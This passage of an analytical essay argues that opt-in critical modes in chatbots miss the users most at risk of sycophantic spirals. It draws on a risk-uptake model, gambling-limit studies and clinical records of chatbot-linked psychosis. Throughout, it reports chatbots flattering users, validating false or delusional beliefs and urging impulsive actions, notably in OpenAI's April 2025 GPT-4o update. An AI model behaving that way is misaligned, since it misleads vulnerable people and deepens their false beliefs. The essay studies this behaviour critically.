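# Why opt-in critical modes fail the users most vulnerable to sycophantic spirals

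## What sycophantic spirals and opt-in critical modes are

A chatbot is sycophantic when it agrees with, praises or validates a user more than the facts or the merits warrant. Over a long conversation, this can lead some users to become very confident in a false belief. Chatbot companies offer ways to make their chatbots less agreeable, such as a box for standing instructions or a preset personality with a name like Candid, but nearly all of these are off until the user turns them on. They may therefore miss the users who need them most, because someone who enjoys a chatbot's agreement has little reason to look for a setting that would end it. Whether they do depends on what the settings change and how much a user has to do before one of them helps.

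### Sycophancy and spirals

A sycophantic assistant may endorse a mistaken opinion, abandon a correct answer as soon as the user asks "are you sure?", or call a weak business plan brilliant. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval. Sycophancy differs from hallucination, in which a model invents a fact without being prompted to, because a sycophantic model is responding to cues about what the user would like to hear.

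The habit comes largely from training. A chatbot starts as a model that predicts text, learns to imitate a set of good answers, and then goes through reinforcement learning. In that last stage, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the company gives the model a prompt, scores its responses against a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals concern accuracy or safety. Others measure whether people like the answer, for instance through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so training rewards agreement whether or not the user is right, and over many rounds the model becomes more agreeable, even if nobody intends it. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found in 2023 that human raters, and the scoring models that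 learn from their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a truthful one.

A sycophantic spiral is a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce each other until the user holds a false belief with high confidence. Suppose a user wonders whether a pattern in the prime numbers could break modern encryption, and the chatbot calls the idea promising. The user returns with a bolder version, and the chatbot, which bases each reply on the conversation so far, agrees with that too. Each reply looks like new support for the idea, though much of it restates the user's own view in better prose.

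Much of the literature calls this a delusional spiral, but many cases involve no delusion. Everyone holds some false beliefs, and people often drop them when they see good evidence against them. Psychiatrists reserve the word *delusion* for a belief that a person holds fixedly despite clear contrary evidence, and that the person's culture or religion does not explain. Psychosis is a broader state of losing touch with reality, in which delusions may appear alongside hallucinations or disorganised thinking. Someone who spends three weeks on a worthless proof, and gives it up when a mathematician points to the error, has gone through a spiral without having a delusion. The distinction matters for any remedy that works by criticism, because a critical reply can plausibly correct an ordinary false belief but is much less likely to correct a delusion.

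A vulnerable user is anyone with a higher than average chance of entering a spiral, whether or not anyone, the user included, knows it.

### The update of April 2025

The default is what a user gets without choosing anything. In April 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default for everyone by updating GPT-4o, the model that then ran it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public account of the episode. The new version flattered people and, by OpenAI's own description, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it edited the system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

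OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined badly. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believed that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Its tests before launch had mostly gone well, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to launch it because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

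That trial is a problem for any remedy that relies on users to object. The people who tried the flattering version rated it well, at least in aggregate and over a short period. Users also had little warning, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not actively announce it. Other users noticed and complained once the update reached everyone, but their complaints helped the people who hadn't noticed only because OpenAI then changed the default back. A user who distrusted the praise could have written "stop flattering me" in ChatGPT's existing custom instructions, but that would have protected only that user's account.

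OpenAI's response mixed two kinds of remedy. A model-side remedy sits in the model or the product and works without any action by the user; the rollback was one, and so were the company's promises to steer training away from sycophancy and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. A user-side remedy works through what the user knows or does. OpenAI promised more of these as well, among them a choice of personalities, on the ground that "a single default can't capture every preference". The idea was not new. Three months before the update, OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* (2025) had presented ChatGPT as a tool that people teach about their preferences, so that one person's version may respond very differently from another's by design. (GPT-4o itself outlived the episode: OpenAI withdrew it later that year, brought it back for paying users and set its retirement from ChatGPT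 for February 2026.)

### The controls on offer in December 2026

A critical mode is any setting, preset, standing instruction or prompt that tells a chatbot to challenge the user more than it does by default. An opt-in protection is off until the user turns it on, unlike an opt-out protection, which is on by default and can be turned off. The critical modes in the main consumer chatbots are opt-in, and most of them are general style controls that a user can adjust to make the chatbot more critical.

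ChatGPT has the largest set of these options. Its custom instructions are free text that applies across chats, and OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) describes them as a place for preferences about tone, detail and focus. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT was being too polite so I changed it* suggests lines such as "Be more blunt in your tone". Custom instructions were still available in the second half of 2026, but they don't always apply. According to OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes (2026), temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history, ignore them unless the user asks for personalised responses when opening the chat, and the user cannot change that choice later. OpenAI also plans to retire custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share, so anyone who has built a harsh critic that way will have to move it to a plugin.

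The presets are ready-made personalities. OpenAI offered seven besides the default when it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and six remain: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI retired the seventh, Nerdy, after finding that a reward signal had favoured answers mentioning goblins and gremlins, and that the pattern had spread beyond the preset. Candid is the closest of the six to a critical mode. OpenAI describes it as giving honest feedback, with clear callouts of risks and gaps, and recommends it for gut checks on plans "where sugarcoating would get in the way". Efficient gives short, plain answers, and Cynical combines sarcasm with practical help.

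Another set of menus, also still live, lets users choose More, Default or Less for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis and formatting. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* dates them to 19 December 2025. They arrived when some users were complaining that the latest model sounded rude, and Engadget presented them as welcome news for people who wanted a warmer chatbot.

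Users can write account-wide "Instructions for Claude" and separate instructions for a single project, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*. Anthropic is phasing out a third control, styles, which governed how Claude phrased its answers. Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* announces the removal of the Concise, Explanatory and Formal styles. Styles that users wrote for themselves become skills, which are sets of instructions that a user can call up in a chat, but Anthropic leaves the migrated skills disabled. A user who wrote a style called "tough reviewer" will have to enable it in the settings and then type "/tough-reviewer-style" to apply it.

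The nearest equivalent in Gemini, Google's chatbot, is a list of saved facts and preferences. An older Google guide, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, gives the example "Always give me vegetarian recipes", and a user could also add "always tell me where I'm wrong". At the time of the guide, users under 18 could not use the feature. The menus have since changed, but in November 2026 Google's index of Gemini help topics still included one on managing memory and customising responses. In Gmail and Docs, Gemini's instructions have their own settings menu.

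Anyone can also use a one-off prompt, typing "be critical" or "argue the other side" into any chatbot without a menu or an account. The request applies only to that conversation, so the user has to think of it again in the next one.

### A blunt tone and a willingness to disagree

OpenAI tells users that choosing a personality changes how ChatGPT communicates but not its abilities or safety rules. At the GPT-5.1 launch, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that the presets differ in response style but have the same capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, turning warmth down makes the tone more emotionally neutral without changing the length or completeness of an answer.

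Tone and disagreement are separate things, though they are easily confused. Suppose the user with the prime-number idea asks for a verdict. The reply "Correct. This breaks RSA. Publish it." is blunt but sycophantic. "I can see how much work went into this, and I'm sorry to say the second step fails" is warm and gives the user the answer they need. A person who has switched to a curt chatbot may even trust its agreement more, assuming that a chatbot that isn't polite has no reason to flatter. This is a conjecture, but it would make a blunt sycophantic chatbot worse than a gushing one.

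OpenAI's sample answers differ widely in style but reach the same judgment. When a user asks whether they are overthinking a message that has gone unanswered for an hour, the Efficient sample reads "You are assuming intent from silence", the Cynical one makes a joke about a season's worth of plot twists, and the Friendly one compares the worry to a loose tooth. All of them, including the default, discourage the user from reading much into the silence.

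A test of sycophancy therefore has to assess substance. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes one such test from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). An automatic classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position under challenge, gave praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. Changing only Claude's tone would not affect most of these criteria. The classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

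The presets may still affect how often the model agrees with users. "Same capabilities" describes what the model can do, and a model that can disagree may do so more or less often depending on its instructions. Candid's description promises more than a change of tone, but its actual effect has to be measured. Simo recognised that customisation could also make a model too agreeable. She wrote that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, and that it is "pretty clear why that wouldn't be a good idea".

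### What has to happen before an opt-in protection works

Between a setting that exists and a user it protects there are five steps.

1. The user notices a risk. Someone has to suspect that the chatbot's agreement is unreliable, or that their own judgment might be slipping.
2. The user wants criticism. It is possible to know that a chatbot flatters and to prefer it that way.
3. The user finds the control. In ChatGPT this means opening the profile menu, then Personalization, then a menu called "Base style and tone", and guessing that Candid is the relevant entry. The label gives no hint that the choice has anything to do with false beliefs. Simo reports that many people prefer simple, guided controls to open-ended ones, while the control that can ask for disagreement most precisely is an empty text box.
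4. The user keeps it on. One click reverses a preset. A saved memory that conflicts with it can override it, OpenAI notes, and so can things the user says during a chat. Product changes can switch a control off too, as with Claude's migrated styles.
5. The control works. It has to change what the chatbot is willing to say as well as how it says it, and go on doing so through a very long conversation. Simo conceded that before GPT-5.1 a personality a user had defined sometimes drifted as a chat went on, and said that instructions now hold across multiple turns. A spiral can run to far more than a few turns.

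The losses compound across steps, so if four in five users got past each one, only about a third would end up with a working protection. The steps are also unlikely to be equally easy for everyone. Some people will skip the first two by luck. For example, a programmer who picks Efficient for help with code will also have it on during late-night conversations about the meaning of life. But this luck depends on people's taste in prose style, which has no obvious connection to their risk of a spiral.

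## How voluntary protection misses the people at highest risk

The number of people who switch on a critical mode is a poor guide to how much harm it prevents, because those people may have been in little danger to begin with. This is the selection problem, in which the people who take up a voluntary protection differ from those who need it, so it prevents less harm than average uptake suggests. Researchers have studied the problem among drivers and gamblers, and the gambling results partly contradict the idea that people at high risk stay away.

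### The share of harm that a protection prevents

Three numbers describe each user. Risk, r, is the user's chance of entering a spiral within some period, such as a year, without the protection. Uptake, u, is the chance that the user has the protection on. Effectiveness, e, is the fraction of the risk that the protection removes while it is on. Multiplying the three gives the harm prevented for that user. Adding up those products over all users (Σ means "add up") and dividing by everyone's combined risk gives S, the share of all harm prevented:

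S = Σ(r·u·e) / Σr

If e is the same for everyone, the formula becomes:

S = e × [mean(u) + Cov(r,u) / mean(r)]

Mean(u) is average uptake, the figure a company would be most likely to report. Cov(r,u) is the covariance of risk and uptake, which equals mean(r × u) − mean(r) × mean(u). It is positive when riskier users are more likely to have the protection on, negative when they are less likely to, and zero when risk and uptake are unrelated. Dividing it by mean(r), the average risk, puts it on the same scale as uptake. The whole bracket is the share of total risk that belongs to people who have the protection on.

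An invented example shows how large the correction can be. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 20,000 have a 1% risk of a spiral and 980,000 have a 0.01% risk. Without protection, the smaller group would have 200 cases and the larger group 98, for a total of 298. Suppose also that an opt-in critical mode removes 80% of the risk for those who use it, and that 1% of the high-risk group and 10% of everyone else do. Average uptake is 9.8%, but the covariance term subtracts nearly six percentage points, so the mode's users account for only about 4% of the total risk, and the mode prevents about 9 of the 298 cases.

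| Invented version | Uptake, high-risk group | Uptake, everyone else | Risk removed when on | Cases prevented | Share of 298 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 1% | 10% | 80% | 9 | 3% |
| Opt-in, uptake unrelated to risk | 9.8% | 9.8% | 80% | 23 | 8% |
| Opt-out | 60% | 95% | 80% | 170 | 57% |
| Weaker opt-out | 60% | 95% | 30% | 64 | 21% |

Most of the gap between opt-in and opt-out comes from low uptake. In the example, the opt-in mode would prevent only 23 cases even if high-risk users were as likely as everyone else to turn it on, which is 14 more than it actually prevents. High-risk users are also less likely to keep the protection when it is on by default. In the example, 40% of them turn it off, and the opt-out version prevents about 54 fewer cases than it would if the same average uptake were spread evenly across all users.

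The last row matters because a company would probably make a default gentler than a mode it built for volunteers. On these numbers the default could be much gentler, since the opt-in mode would do better only if the default removed less than about 4.4% of the risk. The comparison counts only spirals, though, and ignores the downside of needless criticism for the 980,000 people who were nearly safe anyway. It also depends on the guess that most people would leave the protection on, which is a question for the research on defaults.

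The protection may also work less well for high-risk users. They may argue with a critical reply or rewrite the instruction that produced it, and some may hold delusions that no reply would shift. If the protection removed only 20% of the risk in the high-risk group but still removed 80% in the other, the opt-out version would prevent about 98 cases instead of 170. The number prevented by the opt-in mode would hardly change, at about 8, because so few high-risk users had it on.

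### Seat belts, leaflets and flour

Seat-belt use is a measured case of negative covariance between risk and voluntary protection. In *Estimating Fatality Reductions from Increased Safety Belt Use*, Evans (1987) predicted how many lives an increase in belt use would save. He argued that new wearers should not be treated as average drivers because they crash less often than the drivers who still don't wear a belt, a process he called "selective recruitment". He fitted his estimates to a then-recent finding that non-wearers' crash rate was 53% higher than wearers'.

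If half of all drivers wear belts, and non-wearers crash 53% more often, then wearers account for only about 40% of the crashes. Belts therefore prevent about a fifth less harm than average uptake suggests. This loss is much smaller than in the chatbot example, where selection removes 60% of the apparent benefit, so the uptake figures invented for that example are somewhat pessimistic. Careful drivers also start wearing belts first, so early gains in belt use save fewer lives than expected, and the remaining non-wearers are the people belts would help most.

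Seat belts also show why effectiveness is hard to estimate from volunteers. According to *Safety-belt effectiveness* (1996), a belt's protection falls from 100% in very mild crashes to zero in very severe ones, and estimates that ignore severity are badly biased. If reckless drivers skip the belt and also crash harder, a simple comparison of wearers and non-wearers overstates the belt's benefit. Comparing users of ChatGPT's Candid preset with everybody else has the same problem. A lower rate of spirals among Candid users might be due to the preset, or to the scepticism of people who choose it.

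In public health, the usual concern is how much a measure requires of the people it is meant to help. *Why Are Some Population Interventions for Diet and Obesity More Equitable* (Adams, Mytton and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "agency" for the personal resources, such as time, money, understanding and willpower, that someone must use to benefit. The paper compares two ways of getting folic acid to women who are trying to conceive. A leaflet works only if a woman sees it, reads it, understands it, buys the supplements and takes them. Adding folic acid to all commercial wheat flour works for anyone who keeps eating bread. The paper's illustration assumes that a fifth of the women drop out at each step, so the leaflet loses far more of them because it has more steps.

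Like the leaflet, an opt-in critical mode protects users only if they get through a series of steps, in this case five. Adams and colleagues point out that small inequalities at each step can multiply into large ones at the end. If users in one group have a 90% chance of getting past each step and users in another have a 70% chance, 59% of the first group and 17% of the second end up protected. This gap can arise even if neither group refuses the protection outright.

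The evidence on diet broadly supports the argument. According to Adams and colleagues, information campaigns about folic acid widen the gap in folate levels between richer and poorer women more than fortified food does. A systematic review, *The impact of the consumer and neighbourhood food environment on dietary intake*, found that measures such as discounts at the till and changes in what shops stock tended to improve diets more than labels or cash-back offers that shoppers had to claim. But most of this work compares rich people with poor people, or one measure with another, and doesn't test whether the people at highest individual risk are the ones who drop out. Adams and colleagues also acknowledge that information is sometimes necessary, and that publicity about fortified flour might make women more likely to read leaflets about folic acid.

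Governments, like chatbot companies, rely on high-agency measures. *Is Obesity Policy in England Fit for Purpose?* classified 312 English policies from 1992 to 2020 by how much they required of individuals. It put 43% in the most demanding category and 19% in the least demanding.

### What gamblers do with voluntary limits

Gambling limits are a closer match for critical modes. A gambler sets a limit while calm to restrain himself when he is less calm, and the company that provides the limit earns money when he keeps gambling. Researchers can also sort gamblers by risk with a standard questionnaire, the Problem Gambling Severity Index, and see which groups set limits.

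The Australian state of Victoria built a voluntary system called YourPlay into its gaming machines. Players could get a card, set limits on time and money, and receive warnings as they approached them. The scheme ran in every gaming venue in the state, but *Evaluation of YourPlay* (Whetton, O'Neil and colleagues, 2019) found that players had a card in use for only 0.01% of the money staked in hotels and clubs in 2017–18. Comparable voluntary schemes elsewhere had reached between 0.8% and 13%. One venue manager told the researchers that "it's really hard to get people to want to use it".

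Part of the trouble was getting a working card. Researchers posing as customers tried to join with a specified limit, and 24 of the 157 attempts they could check succeeded. Staff at some venues talked them out of it. Other gamblers knew about the scheme but thought it was meant for other people. In a telephone survey of those who had heard of YourPlay but didn't use it, 41% said they seldom gambled, and 34% said they didn't need it or didn't see their gambling as a problem. Some worried that carrying the card would mark them as having a problem, which private chatbot settings at least avoid.

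As the selection problem predicts, awareness of YourPlay was somewhat lower among people at risk. In the telephone survey, 41% of no-risk gamblers had heard of it, against 31% of low-risk gamblers and 34% of those at moderate risk or with a gambling problem. But among the 85 surveyed cardholders whom Whetton and colleagues could classify, 45% were problem gamblers, compared with 2.5% of Victoria's machine gamblers as a whole.

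That result is evidence against the selection problem, and it is too large to dismiss, but it is uncertain. Only 8.3% of the people invited replied, and everyone invited had previously agreed to take part in research. Cardholders were also heavy gamblers, and among Victorians who gambled at least weekly, 21% were problem gamblers anyway. Even so, people with a gambling problem seem to have been more likely than average to get a card.

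The median daily loss limit on YourPlay cards was $50,000, and the most common was $1 million. Limits that high will never stop anyone or even trigger a warning. They are largely explained by a rule at the Melbourne casino, where players had to use YourPlay, with some limit set, to switch a machine into its "unrestricted" mode. Many players seem to have signed up for the protection to get access to the riskier mode. Players could also override a limit and keep gambling with the card in the machine.

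Custom instructions also let users set up a critical mode that is useless. A user in the middle of a spiral might well think "Challenge me, but stay open to radical ideas" is a strict instruction.

The pattern is similar in Australian online betting, though more people use limits. Licensed operators there must offer customers deposit limits and prompt them to set one. In *A behavioural trial of voluntary opt-out pre-commitment for online wagering in Australia*, Hing, Browne and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,249 regular bettors. They found that 31.9% had a deposit limit and that problem gamblers were significantly more likely than others to have one.

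Hing and colleagues present four figures as the proportion of each risk group with a deposit limit: 39.5% for problem gamblers, 23.2% for those at moderate risk, 18.9% for those at low risk and 18.4% for non-problem gamblers. The figures are much more likely to be each group's share of all limit-setters, because they add up to exactly 100%. The equivalent figures from a second, larger survey also add up to 100%, allowing for rounding. In that survey, 58.8% of the whole sample had a limit of some kind, which would be impossible if the highest rate in any group were 45.6%, as reported. If the figures are shares, problem gamblers made up 39.5% of the people with deposit limits in the first survey. The direction of the difference between groups probably stands, but its size is unknown.

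Here too, many limits were loose. More than half of those in the smaller survey were at least twice what the bettor usually deposited, and one in seven was at least ten times as much. About a third of the people with a limit had raised it in the previous four weeks. Hing and colleagues report that most higher-risk gamblers had no deposit limit, and they point to earlier research in which gamblers denied having a problem or didn't want to spend less. Lower-risk bettors who went without a limit did so because they already felt in control.

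Uptake of voluntary limits varies widely between settings. *Limit-setting in online gambling* (Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that put it anywhere from about 1% to 90%. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes an analysis of almost 50,000 gamblers in which 1.31% had chosen to set a limit. Like the Australian work, Marionneau and colleagues conclude that people with gambling problems are more likely to set a voluntary limit, and that they set higher ones.

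A randomised trial in Finland separates uptake from benefit more clearly than any of these surveys. In *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) followed 4,328 new customers of an online gambling operator, who mainly played slots, for 90 days. Some customers saw a prompt to set a deposit limit of any size, while the rest had to find the option in their profile. Only 6.5% of the unprompted customers set a limit, compared with 45% of those who saw the prompt while registering.

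The prompt also changed who set a limit. Among unprompted customers, those who set a limit lost more money than those who didn't. Among customers prompted at registration, those who set a limit and left it alone lost less than those who set none. The people who set limits without a prompt were a high-risk group, and the prompt brought in cautious people as well. It raised uptake sevenfold but didn't measurably reduce losses, either among prompted customers as a whole or among the most active tenth, presumably because customers chose their own limits and could raise them after a week's wait. High uptake can't make up for a protection that has almost no effect, and the same is true of a critical mode, whether it is opt-in or on by default.

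### What changes when limits are compulsory

Norway's gambling rules show what loss limits people choose when they have to set one. In 2016 the state-controlled operator Norsk Tipping began requiring every player to set a monthly loss limit of at most 20,000 kroner (about €1,700). Norsk Rikstoto, which runs horse-race betting, came under the same rule in 2021. In *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior*, Tørdal, Leino and Pallesen (2025) compared the limits that 104,413 Rikstoto customers had in 2021 with the operator's rating of their gambling risk in 2023.

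Two-thirds of the customers had chosen a limit of 5,000 kroner or less, and 2.0% of them were later rated as moderate or high risk. Another 15% had chosen no limit and got the default of 5,000 kroner, and 4.4% of them were rated as moderate or high risk. Among those who had chosen between 12,001 and 20,000 kroner, 46.0% were. That last group was 11% of the customers but, on these numbers, contained nearly 60% of everyone at moderate or high risk. Risk rose very steeply with the limit, although some of that pattern is built in because the operator's algorithm uses loss limits to rate risk.

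Compulsory limits therefore ensured that everyone set one, but players still chose the amount. Those at highest risk set the highest limits, so only the ceiling constrained them much. Norsk Tipping likewise calls the maximum a safety net for people who are unable to limit themselves. Its players set limits of 3,600 kroner a month on average, Gaming Intelligence reported. Tørdal and colleagues suggest that a ceiling of 5,000 kroner could protect more people.

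It is harder to say whether the ceilings have reduced harm. Norway had an estimated 55,000 problem gamblers in 2019 and about 23,000 when researchers repeated the survey, according to Focus Gaming News' *Survey shows notable drop in gambling harm in Norway*. But the regulator credits several measures, including tighter loss limits, a register of debts, and blocks on payments to illegal operators, and nobody can say how much of the fall is due to the limits. *Gambling problems halved in Norway thanks to successful policy*, from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, also credits restrictions on advertising.

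Gamblers can also avoid a limit by switching operators. In a survey of 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers, summarised in *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data*, very few said they had done so after reaching their limit. But *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems* studied a weekly deposit limit that Sweden's government imposed during the pandemic, and found that many of the heavy gamblers it affected at one operator went on to play at others. Online casino play elsewhere was especially common among those at risk. Norwegians also lost an estimated 1.9 billion kroner to offshore operators in 2025, according to Focus Gaming News' *Norwegian regulator hails drop in participation in unlicensed offshore gambling*. In the formula, someone who leaves has an uptake of zero. Chatbot users can leave more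 easily than Norwegian gamblers, because no state monopoly restricts their choice and they can open a rival chatbot in another browser tab.

Victoria eventually replaced voluntary limits at the casino with compulsory ones. The Premier of Victoria's *Keeping Patrons Safe From Gambling Harm* (2023) announced that from 14 December everyone who used a gaming machine there would have to set limits on time and losses, and that anyone who reached a limit would be locked out for a day or a week. In 2018, under the voluntary scheme, about 8,200 people used a YourPlay card at the casino for the first time. More than 400,000 registered in the first year of compulsory cards, according to Crown Resorts' *Crown Melbourne Welcomes Carded Play Throughout Victoria* (2024). But the state regulator, the VGCCC, found that in roughly the first seven months 22 customers had been able to keep playing after reaching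 a limit.

The state then tested compulsory accounts in 43 venues outside the casino, as a minister's department told the Parliament of Victoria in May 2026. This time players needed an account but did not have to set a loss limit. Campaigners quoted in Eastern Melburnian's *A complete waste of time* objected that the trial made everything compulsory except the part that could cap a gambler's losses.

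### Which way the covariance runs for critical modes

We have found no published data on who turns on critical modes, so we can only infer whether people at higher risk are more or less likely to use them. The seat-belt evidence suggests they are less likely, while most of the gambling evidence suggests they are more likely. Which comparison is better depends on how users learn that something is wrong.

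Gamblers get a clear signal of harm because they lose money. In the Finnish trial, the people who set limits without being prompted were people who lost a lot, and some may have set limits because of those losses. A user in a spiral gets nearly the opposite signal, because the theory seems to be coming together, the chatbot agrees, and evidence of harm, such as a neglected job or a worried spouse, looks like a sacrifice for important work. They have little reason to seek criticism. Meanwhile, people who distrust chatbot praise are likely to choose a critical mode, but were probably at low risk already. On this reasoning, people at higher risk are less likely to opt in, at least among those who have never had a spiral. This inference depends heavily on how well users can judge their own risk, which is a separate question.

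There is a decent case that opt-in modes do reach some people at high risk. People who have been through an episode know what the protection is for, and they may opt in at high rates, as may people who feel uneasy about how much they use a chatbot. A relative might also change the setting for them. Heavy users are more likely to come across the setting because they spend more time in the app, so if long hours raise the risk of a spiral, uptake could rise with risk even among users who aren't worried. Similar exposure may partly explain why many YourPlay cardholders are problem gamblers, since people who gamble every week regularly see the posters.

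If the optimists are right, and 40% of the high-risk group and 20% of everyone else in the invented population opt in, the covariance becomes positive. The mode then prevents about 80 of the 298 cases, which is far better than 9 but less than half of what the opt-out version achieves. Even if every high-risk user and 10% of the rest opted in, the mode would prevent about 168 cases, roughly as many as an opt-out version would if two in five high-risk users turned it off. Low uptake among high-risk users is therefore enough to make the case against relying on opt-in, even when uptake among everyone else is lower and the covariance is positive.

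Someone who opts in because of a spiral does so too late to prevent it. A critical mode that appeals mainly to people who have recovered from a spiral might prevent many relapses but almost no first episodes, and average uptake would not show this difference.

Companies could use records they already hold to find out whether people who opt in to critical modes are at higher or lower risk than those who don't. OpenAI knows which accounts use Candid or have custom instructions that ask for criticism, and an automatic classifier of the kind Anthropic has used to detect sycophancy could estimate how often each account's earlier conversations showed signs of a spiral. The estimate has to use conversations from the months before the user changed the setting, because a mode that works will make its users look safer afterwards. The comparison group has to be people who had the same options but kept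 the defaults.

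## Who is at risk of a spiral, and whether they can know it

Most people at risk of a first episode probably can't tell that they are, which limits how many first episodes an opt-in critical mode could prevent. Many have never had a diagnosis that would warn them, and people in a psychotic episode often don't realise they are ill. Healthy people have a milder version of this problem, because they tend to think others are easier to influence than they are.

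### Users, conversations and patients

Nobody knows how many people enter a spiral each year. The published figures count different things, and some look more alike than they are.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put weekly users at 800 million earlier that month, so the estimate would equal about 560,000 people.

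That figure could be too high, because OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and false alarms can outnumber real cases when a condition is rare. If one user in 10,000 were ill, and a detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000, it would flag about ten healthy users for every ill one. Some of the users who are ill will also have been ill before they used ChatGPT. The figure could also be too low as a count of spirals, because it leaves out people who hold a false belief but show no signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

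*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to rate about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, all from one week in December 2025, for "reality distortion potential", the potential to leave the user with false beliefs. Severe cases, such as Claude confirming a delusional belief or presenting fabricated information as fact, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate cases, such as Claude validating a questionable belief or failing to challenge a misperception, made up about 1 in 245, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

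Claude rarely invented the false belief. In moderate and severe cases, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation of something the user already thought, and most of these conversations escalated as users built on each confirmation. In 0.048% of all conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on it. They consider this a lower bound because people often act after the chat ends.

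These rates don't show what share of users is affected. Suppose everyone has ten conversations with Claude a week. If every severe conversation came from a different person, about 0.76% of users would have one each week. If the affected users had only severe conversations, the share would be 0.076%. The study looked at each conversation in isolation, so it can't narrow this tenfold range.

Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health. Only 11 of these cases mainly involved delusions, and others involved suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the research group, calls the cases the tip of the iceberg, because the search could find only what clinicians had written down.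 *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, which found 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use.

| Source | What it counts | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users | A typical week in 2025 |
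| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% of Claude conversations | One week in December 2025 |
| Aarhus University | Patients whose notes suggest any harm from a chatbot | 0.07% of psychiatric patients | September 2022 to June 2025 |
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose notes suggest that a chatbot worsened psychosis | 0.013% of mental health patients | December 2022 to April 2026 |

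It is a coincidence that three of the four shares are close to 0.07%. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure converges with OpenAI's, which include an estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But there is no reason to expect a share of patients over more than three years to match a share of messages. The two hospital figures are easier to compare. If we count only patients with delusions, the Danish share falls to 0.02%, fairly close to Vanderbilt's 0.013%.

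Both hospital figures are probably too low. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the New York Times about their experience with patients who used chatbots, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. One of them, a Vanderbilt psychologist, reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. That is a quarter of the number Bergson and colleagues found in the whole centre's records over more than three years.

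### First episodes

The most important Vanderbilt result for opt-in protection is that 17 of the 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, or 61%, were in their first episode. Bergson and colleagues searched clinicians' notes for AI-related keywords and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, which left 73 people. Two raters then read the notes and sorted the patients by how AI came up. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and only 8 of them were in a first episode. The remaining 17 had used AI for something harmless, such as finding recipes, and 3 of them were in a first episode.

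Before a first psychotic episode, a person has no diagnosis of psychosis and no psychiatrist asking about chatbots, so they have no obvious reason to open ChatGPT's settings and choose Candid.

However, 24 of the 28 patients had a history of outpatient treatment, and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. Only four had no outpatient history, so at least 13 of the 17 first-episode patients had one, assuming the records refer to care before the episode. Many of them therefore probably knew they had a mental health problem, but not that it was the kind that would make a flattering chatbot especially dangerous.

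The 61% is uncertain because it comes from 28 people at one hospital and depends on a classification that nobody has validated clinically. A doctor meeting a psychotic patient for the first time probably asks more about recent habits than one who has known the patient for ten years, so is more likely to record chatbot use. The comparison with harmless users may also exaggerate the difference, because people with long illnesses have longer records, which are more likely to mention a harmless use such as asking a chatbot for a recipe. The paper doesn't report how many of Vanderbilt's first-episode patients had no trouble with chatbots, so we can't tell from it how risky a chatbot is for someone at that stage.

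### Signs of risk in a conversation

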